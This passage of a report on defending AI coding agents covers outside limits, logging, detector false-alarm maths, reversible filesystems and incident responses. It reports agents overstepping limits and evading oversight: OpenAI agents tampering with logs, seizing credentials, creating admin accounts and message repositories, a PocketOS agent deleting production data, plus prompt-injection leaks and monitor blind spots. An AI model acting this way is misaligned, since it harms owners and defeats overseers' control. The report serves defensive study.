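The effects of confirmation and data-flow tracking on task completion are hard to interpret because the figures come from different groups of tasks. GPT-5.6-luna completed 40 per cent of its tasks without a defence, 26 per cent with confirmation and 67 per cent with tracking. Wang and colleagues think the model either stopped when confirmation was required or could not carry out a step that the user had declined. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence. Tracking is very unlikely to have improved GPT-5.6-luna's performance, so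 the tasks in the tracking group were probably easier.

### Limits outside the model and better judgement inside it

Limits are worth enforcing outside the model because they then don't depend on the model's judgement. Kodathala tested 15 models with eight attacks based on recorded failures of live agents. The fully tested models refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With a gateway enforcing such limits, none of the attacks succeeded against any model. Eight attacks are a small sample, and Kodathala designed the gateway, but the variation between models is a good reason not to rely on refusal alone.

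One argument for relying on training is that better-trained models now resist most known injections, as ROGUE-AI's reruns of public exploits suggest. Training also spares users much of the work that limits outside the model create, such as answering extra prompts and writing policies. A well-trained model can follow a project's setup instructions while ignoring a planted request in the same file. CaMeL makes this difficult because it separates planning from reading.

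Despite these advantages, resistance to known attacks may not hold against adaptive ones, and it does not address the other causes of harm. GPT-5.6-luna, which seldom followed injected text, ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions because the user had asked it to install the skill. Training could reduce such mistakes too, but a model cannot avoid a hazard if nothing in its context reveals it.

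Outside limits can't prevent harm that uses only the permissions a task needs, such as deleting the wrong file in a project that the agent is supposed to edit. Kodathala acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can also produce a result the user never wanted. When a good edit and a bad one need the same permission, only someone or something that understands the task can tell them apart, and a better model helps most in these cases.

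The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two because strict limits alone may block too much useful work. Outside limits make most sense where the possible harm is severe and the task doesn't need the access. A coding agent that is fixing a search page doesn't need to write to the live database, so withholding that login doesn't hinder its work. It does need to change the project's files, so the user still depends on the model's judgement for those changes.

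## Detection and recovery, and why they are paired with prevention

When an agent makes a bad edit that its permissions allow, the user can still notice and undo it, but this requires useful records, alerts that someone will read, and a recovery method set up in advance.

### What to log

As the GitHub leak showed, a service can't tell an agent's misuse of a valid credential from the account owner's ordinary work.

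Security software on an employee's computer has a similar gap. It records files, programs and network connections, but not the request that led to them. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket, after which the agent reads SSH keys and contacts a web address. Either action could be part of legitimate work, so they look suspicious only when compared with the user's request.

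To make that comparison, an investigator needs answers to four questions. The table applies them to the leak through a bug report.

| Question | What to record | In the bug-report leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Who authorised the action?** | The user, the agent, the session, and any approval or permission used | The developer, who asked for a bug fix |
| **What text preceded it?** | The user's prompt and everything the agent retrieved, with sources and versions | A stranger's report containing a planted instruction |
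| **Which tool ran?** | The tool, its arguments and result, and the decision of any permission check | A read from a private repository, then a public pull request |
| **What changed?** | Files, data and permissions before and after, and anything sent out | Private code became public |

Services could also record the agent separately from its user. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan notes that an existing OAuth extension lets a token name both a program and the person it acts for.

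In Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's proposed passkey design, the program that holds the agent's keys writes a signed record whenever it approves or refuses a request. The record lists the agent, the person whose permission it used, the action, the target and the outcome. The records form a chain of hashes, so deleting or altering one breaks the chain. Every service the agent contacts receives the latest hash as independent evidence. File edits need no credential, so they bypass this program. The harness can report them, but the design labels those reports as coming from the agent's own software.

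Zhang and colleagues add that a log should record when the output of one step becomes the input of another. This would help an investigator trace a planted rule from an email into the agent's memory and then into a later session.

OpenAI observed its agents tampering with logs, but none of the tampering changed the copies that its graders and monitors read. *SoK* recommends append-only logs, which accept new entries but do not allow changes to old ones.

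A log this complete will also contain secrets, because keys turn up in prompts and tool results. *SoK* suggests storing only hashes of a tool's arguments and results, which keeps the keys out of the log. A company that also needs the full text should keep it in a separate store that few people can open.

### A million tool calls with 20 harmful ones

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the others. With these illustrative figures, the company gets

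- 20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts
- 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

About 1 alert in 264 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the staff need more than 400 hours to find the 19 real ones.

In general, let b be the share of calls that are harmful (the base rate), d the share of harmful calls that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless calls that set it off. The probability that an alert is real is

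bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Because b is so small, the result depends far more on f than on d. Raising d to 100 per cent would add one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to about 1 in 53,000.

Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also with 20 harmful records in a million. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson also cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false.

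A company can improve these odds by checking fewer calls. Suppose all 20 harmful calls are among the 10,000 that delete data, change permissions or send something outside the company. If the detector examines only those, it still raises 19 true alerts but only about 50 false ones. However, it will miss harm from any other kind of call.

The company can also recheck each alert with a slower method that has more information. Uber has used such a system for over ten months, on more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. A cheap model screens every event and sends anything doubtful to a second model, which investigates and can look up the tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policy.

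Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, tested the system on 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks based on Uber's records. It caught 67 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, while rival systems raised up to 40 false alarms. The researchers deliberately prioritised keeping false alarms low over catching more attacks.

The system raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.1 per cent. At that rate, Uber's daily sessions would give staff more than 100 false alarms a day. On AgentDojo, the system caught every attack but raised three false alarms in 93 tasks, which would mean about 300 a day at Uber.

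A detector that works well for one agent may fail on another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on one small model and then used on a second, where it did little better than chance and raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model largely solved the problem. A company that changes its model may therefore have to recalibrate its detector.

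Combining several kinds of evidence helps with detection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector for agents that employees run without approval. Network traffic exposed some of them but was useless for models running on the employee's own computer, which the detector had to find in other ways. Raising an alert on any one signal finds more agents than requiring several signals to agree, but it makes each alert less trustworthy. The detector raised no false alarms in nine harmless episodes, which is far too few to estimate its false alarm rate.

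The number of false alarms a company can tolerate also depends on how it responds to them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting may be acceptable when an intruder moves slowly, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, before the company responds.

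A first response that is easy to reverse suits agents better. *SoK* recommends pausing the agent's tools, or letting it only simulate actions, while someone reviews the alert. The company can also cancel the agent's short-lived credentials and restrict its network access, and it should save the session for the investigation. Pausing an agent for a few minutes does little harm, so the company can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to shut down a live service.

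### What remains after both layers

Suppose agents attempt 200 hazardous actions. A preventive check stops 90 per cent of them, which leaves 20. Detection and recovery undo 80 per cent of those, so 4 do lasting harm. These figures are again illustrative, as are the variations in the table.

| Defences | Actions that do lasting harm, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Detection and reversal only | 40 |
| Prevention only | 20 |
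| Both, failing independently | 4 |
| Both, but half of the 20 also escape detection through a shared weakness | 12 |
| Both, but a quarter of the 20 are irreversible at once | 8 |

Without detection, the preventive check would have to stop 98 per cent of the actions to get down to 4. Raising a check from 90 to 98 per cent may be harder than adding a second layer that is right only 80 per cent of the time, or may block more useful work.

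The number of actions N that do lasting harm is

N(1 − p)(1 − c)

where p is the share that prevention stops and c is the share of the remaining actions that detection reverses. If the two layers have a weakness in common, c can be much lower than the detector's score in a test.

For example, a filter on tool calls and a monitor might both fail to recognise an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet. Suppose 10 of the 20 actions escape both for this reason. Detection reverses 8 of the other 10, so 12 do lasting harm and c is only 40 per cent. Yet if someone tested the detector alone on all 200 actions, it would catch 80 per cent of the 190 that don't exploit the weakness, or 76 per cent overall. A buyer who used that score for c would expect about 5 actions to do lasting harm instead of 12.

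Irreversible actions also limit c. If 5 of the 20 do permanent damage immediately, and detection and recovery can reverse 12 of the other 15, 8 remain. A better detector could not reduce this below 5.

Prevention also lowers the share of alerts that are real. If all 200 actions got through among a million calls, the detector described earlier would raise 190 true alerts and 5,000 false ones. With 180 of those actions blocked, it would raise only 19 true alerts and the same 5,000 false ones. But the blocked attempts are useful evidence. When a rule stops a build script from reading an SSH key, somebody should find out why the script tried, even though no harm occurred.

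### Controls that don't fail together

In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls for several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, which includes recovery. OpenAI reasons that a group of agents would then have to defeat all the controls at once. It also expects capable agents to attack the controls.

The incident shows how hard it is to make controls independent. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network obtained cloud credentials and used them to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers and could have exposed internal systems to the internet. The stolen credentials thus weakened a network boundary that was supposed to hold even if an agent escaped its sandbox.

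OpenAI is adding controls to stop programs from changing their own network boundaries. It also restricts the network access of risky code separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

Prevention and detection can also depend on the same model or the same computer. If one model both approves actions and reviews the logs, wording that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. Uber's sensor reads the session files that agents such as Claude Code keep on the employee's computer, but only once an hour, so a malicious program running under the employee's account could presumably alter a file before the sensor read it. Records kept by outside services would not have this weakness but would lack the prompt, so both are worth keeping.

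OpenAI plans to add tripwires, which are decoys for an intruder to disturb. One example would be a fake key that no task requires. Almost any use of the key would be suspicious, so it should cause few false alarms, but it would catch only an agent that tried to use it.

Controls can also stop being independent over time. OpenAI warns that gaps appear through human error or several changes that seem unrelated to security, so it wants AI agents to keep testing whether its protections still work. OpenAI also has to act on the results, which it largely failed to do with the alerts it received before the intrusion.

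### How YoloFS makes file changes reversible

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, sits between the agent and the real disk and has three main functions:

- **Staging.** YoloFS writes the agent's changes to a separate area. The agent sees its files as if the changes were real, but they reach the real files only if the user commits them.
- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
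- **Gated access.** If no access rule covers a file, YoloFS holds the request until the user answers, and refuses it if no answer comes in time.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with the malicious dependency that reads an SSH key and changes the shell's configuration. The agent runs the build command without an approval prompt. When the dependency's script tries to read the key, YoloFS holds the request and asks the user, who refuses. The change to the shell configuration goes to the staging area. The agent then sees the refused request and the changed file, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another dependency. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

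Programmers already use Git, a version control system, to undo changes, but it offers less protection than YoloFS. Git normally tracks only chosen files within a project, and it stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. With YoloFS, only the user can commit changes or alter the access rules. Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the abandoned changes, so they remain available as evidence.

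In the 11 small projects where a routine command secretly damaged files, Claude Code without YoloFS caused the damage in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, although the researchers had not told it to look for any. In one of the eight, a tool that was supposed to format code deleted two documents. The agent went back to the snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive.

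In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent noticed but took for normal deployment behaviour. The original was still safe on the real disk, and the user could have rejected the deletion after reading the summary, but committing everything unread would have deleted the original there too.

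YoloFS didn't lower Claude Code's success rate on the 112 routine file tasks, and reading and writing a large file took about as long as on a normal filesystem. In a longer test based on work on the Linux kernel, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

Staging also avoids much of the base-rate problem. YoloFS holds every file change until the user has seen a summary, so it doesn't have to pick out the harmful commands. But it works only on Linux and only for files on the computer, so a command that deletes a remote database still takes effect immediately. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other services could offer similar protection, and Railway's delayed deletion already does so for storage volumes.

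### Fast deletions and leaked secrets

Detection may come too late in the worst cases. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert. Automated monitors also need time. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor caught 38 per cent of failures in runs with a Gemini model and 57 per cent in another set of runs. The researchers attribute the gap to how soon the Gemini runs ended after a failure began, typically within four steps, compared with eight in the other set.

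Staging, delayed deletion and offsite backups give the owner more time to respond to a deletion, because they keep the data recoverable for hours or days after the command runs. The owner then has to detect the deletion before that period ends, which is much easier than detecting it before the command finishes.

Nobody can undo the leak of a secret, so defenders have to rely mostly on prevention. At Uber, for example, an hourly sensor found hundreds of credentials that had been accidentally shared outside the company, so Uber added a filter that blocks such leaks as they happen. Li and colleagues report that 97.2 per cent of the filter's flags are correct.

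Detection can still limit what a thief does with a stolen key. In the breach that Mandiant investigated after the Nx attack, the intruders did not create their cloud administrator until the third day. Someone who noticed on the first day that the token had been stolen could have revoked it and probably kept the intruders out of the cloud. The intrusion into Hugging Face also took hours to spread. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour.

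Acting early also leaves less to clean up. By the time OpenAI responded on 20 July, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disable 311 repositories they had used for messages, and then rebuild the compromised cluster.

### Whether strong prevention is enough

Prevention sometimes leaves nothing to detect, as when a test suite has no login for the live database. Removing a hazard is better than monitoring it, especially since monitoring takes staff time and stores employees' prompts.

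But few preventive controls are that complete. OpenAI's agents got past the company's rebuilt package service within two days. In ROGUE-AI's tests, checks on tool calls let through far more harm once the researchers adapted the incidents to get around them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should therefore treat failures as a normal part of running these agents. They compare the agents to ordinary software, which also can't be free of defects and which security teams monitor after release. They offer no experiment to support the comparison, but the results from OpenAI and ROGUE-AI are consistent with it.

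Stricter rules would not always help either. A rule that stopped the deployment script in the YoloFS test would probably also stop legitimate deployments.

A company without detection also can't tell whether its prevention is working. If it has no reports of stolen keys, either no keys were stolen or nobody noticed the theft.

How much detection is worthwhile depends on who has to respond. A developer working alone has no security team to read alerts, and would probably benefit more from a tested backup and a review of staged changes than from a monitor. A company that runs thousands of sessions a day can't review every change by hand, so it has more reason to invest in automated detection.

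### Evidence still missing from deployment

No reliable public figure exists for the share of harmful agent actions that detectors catch in daily use. To calculate one, a company would need to know about the actions its detector missed. Uber's 97.2 per cent covers only what the filter flagged, and its 67 per cent comes from a benchmark. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it claimed that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach.

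It is also unclear how quickly companies contain harmful agents. *SoK* recommends regular drills in which staff record how long containment takes. Published results would help show which harms detection can realistically limit.

The biggest gap concerns weaknesses that prevention and detection share, because c in the calculation depends on how often an action that gets past prevention also escapes detection. Testing each defence separately can't measure this. A company could instead have a red team carry out harmless imitations of dangerous actions on its live systems, without warning the staff who handle alerts. It would count how many actions the preventive controls stopped, how many of the remaining actions staff noticed, and how many they reversed in time. The red team should know about both layers, since an attacker may look for a weakness they share.

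Recovery tools need tests with people. In the YoloFS experiment, a program simulated the user. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a tired developer would notice the same deletion among hundreds of staged changes.
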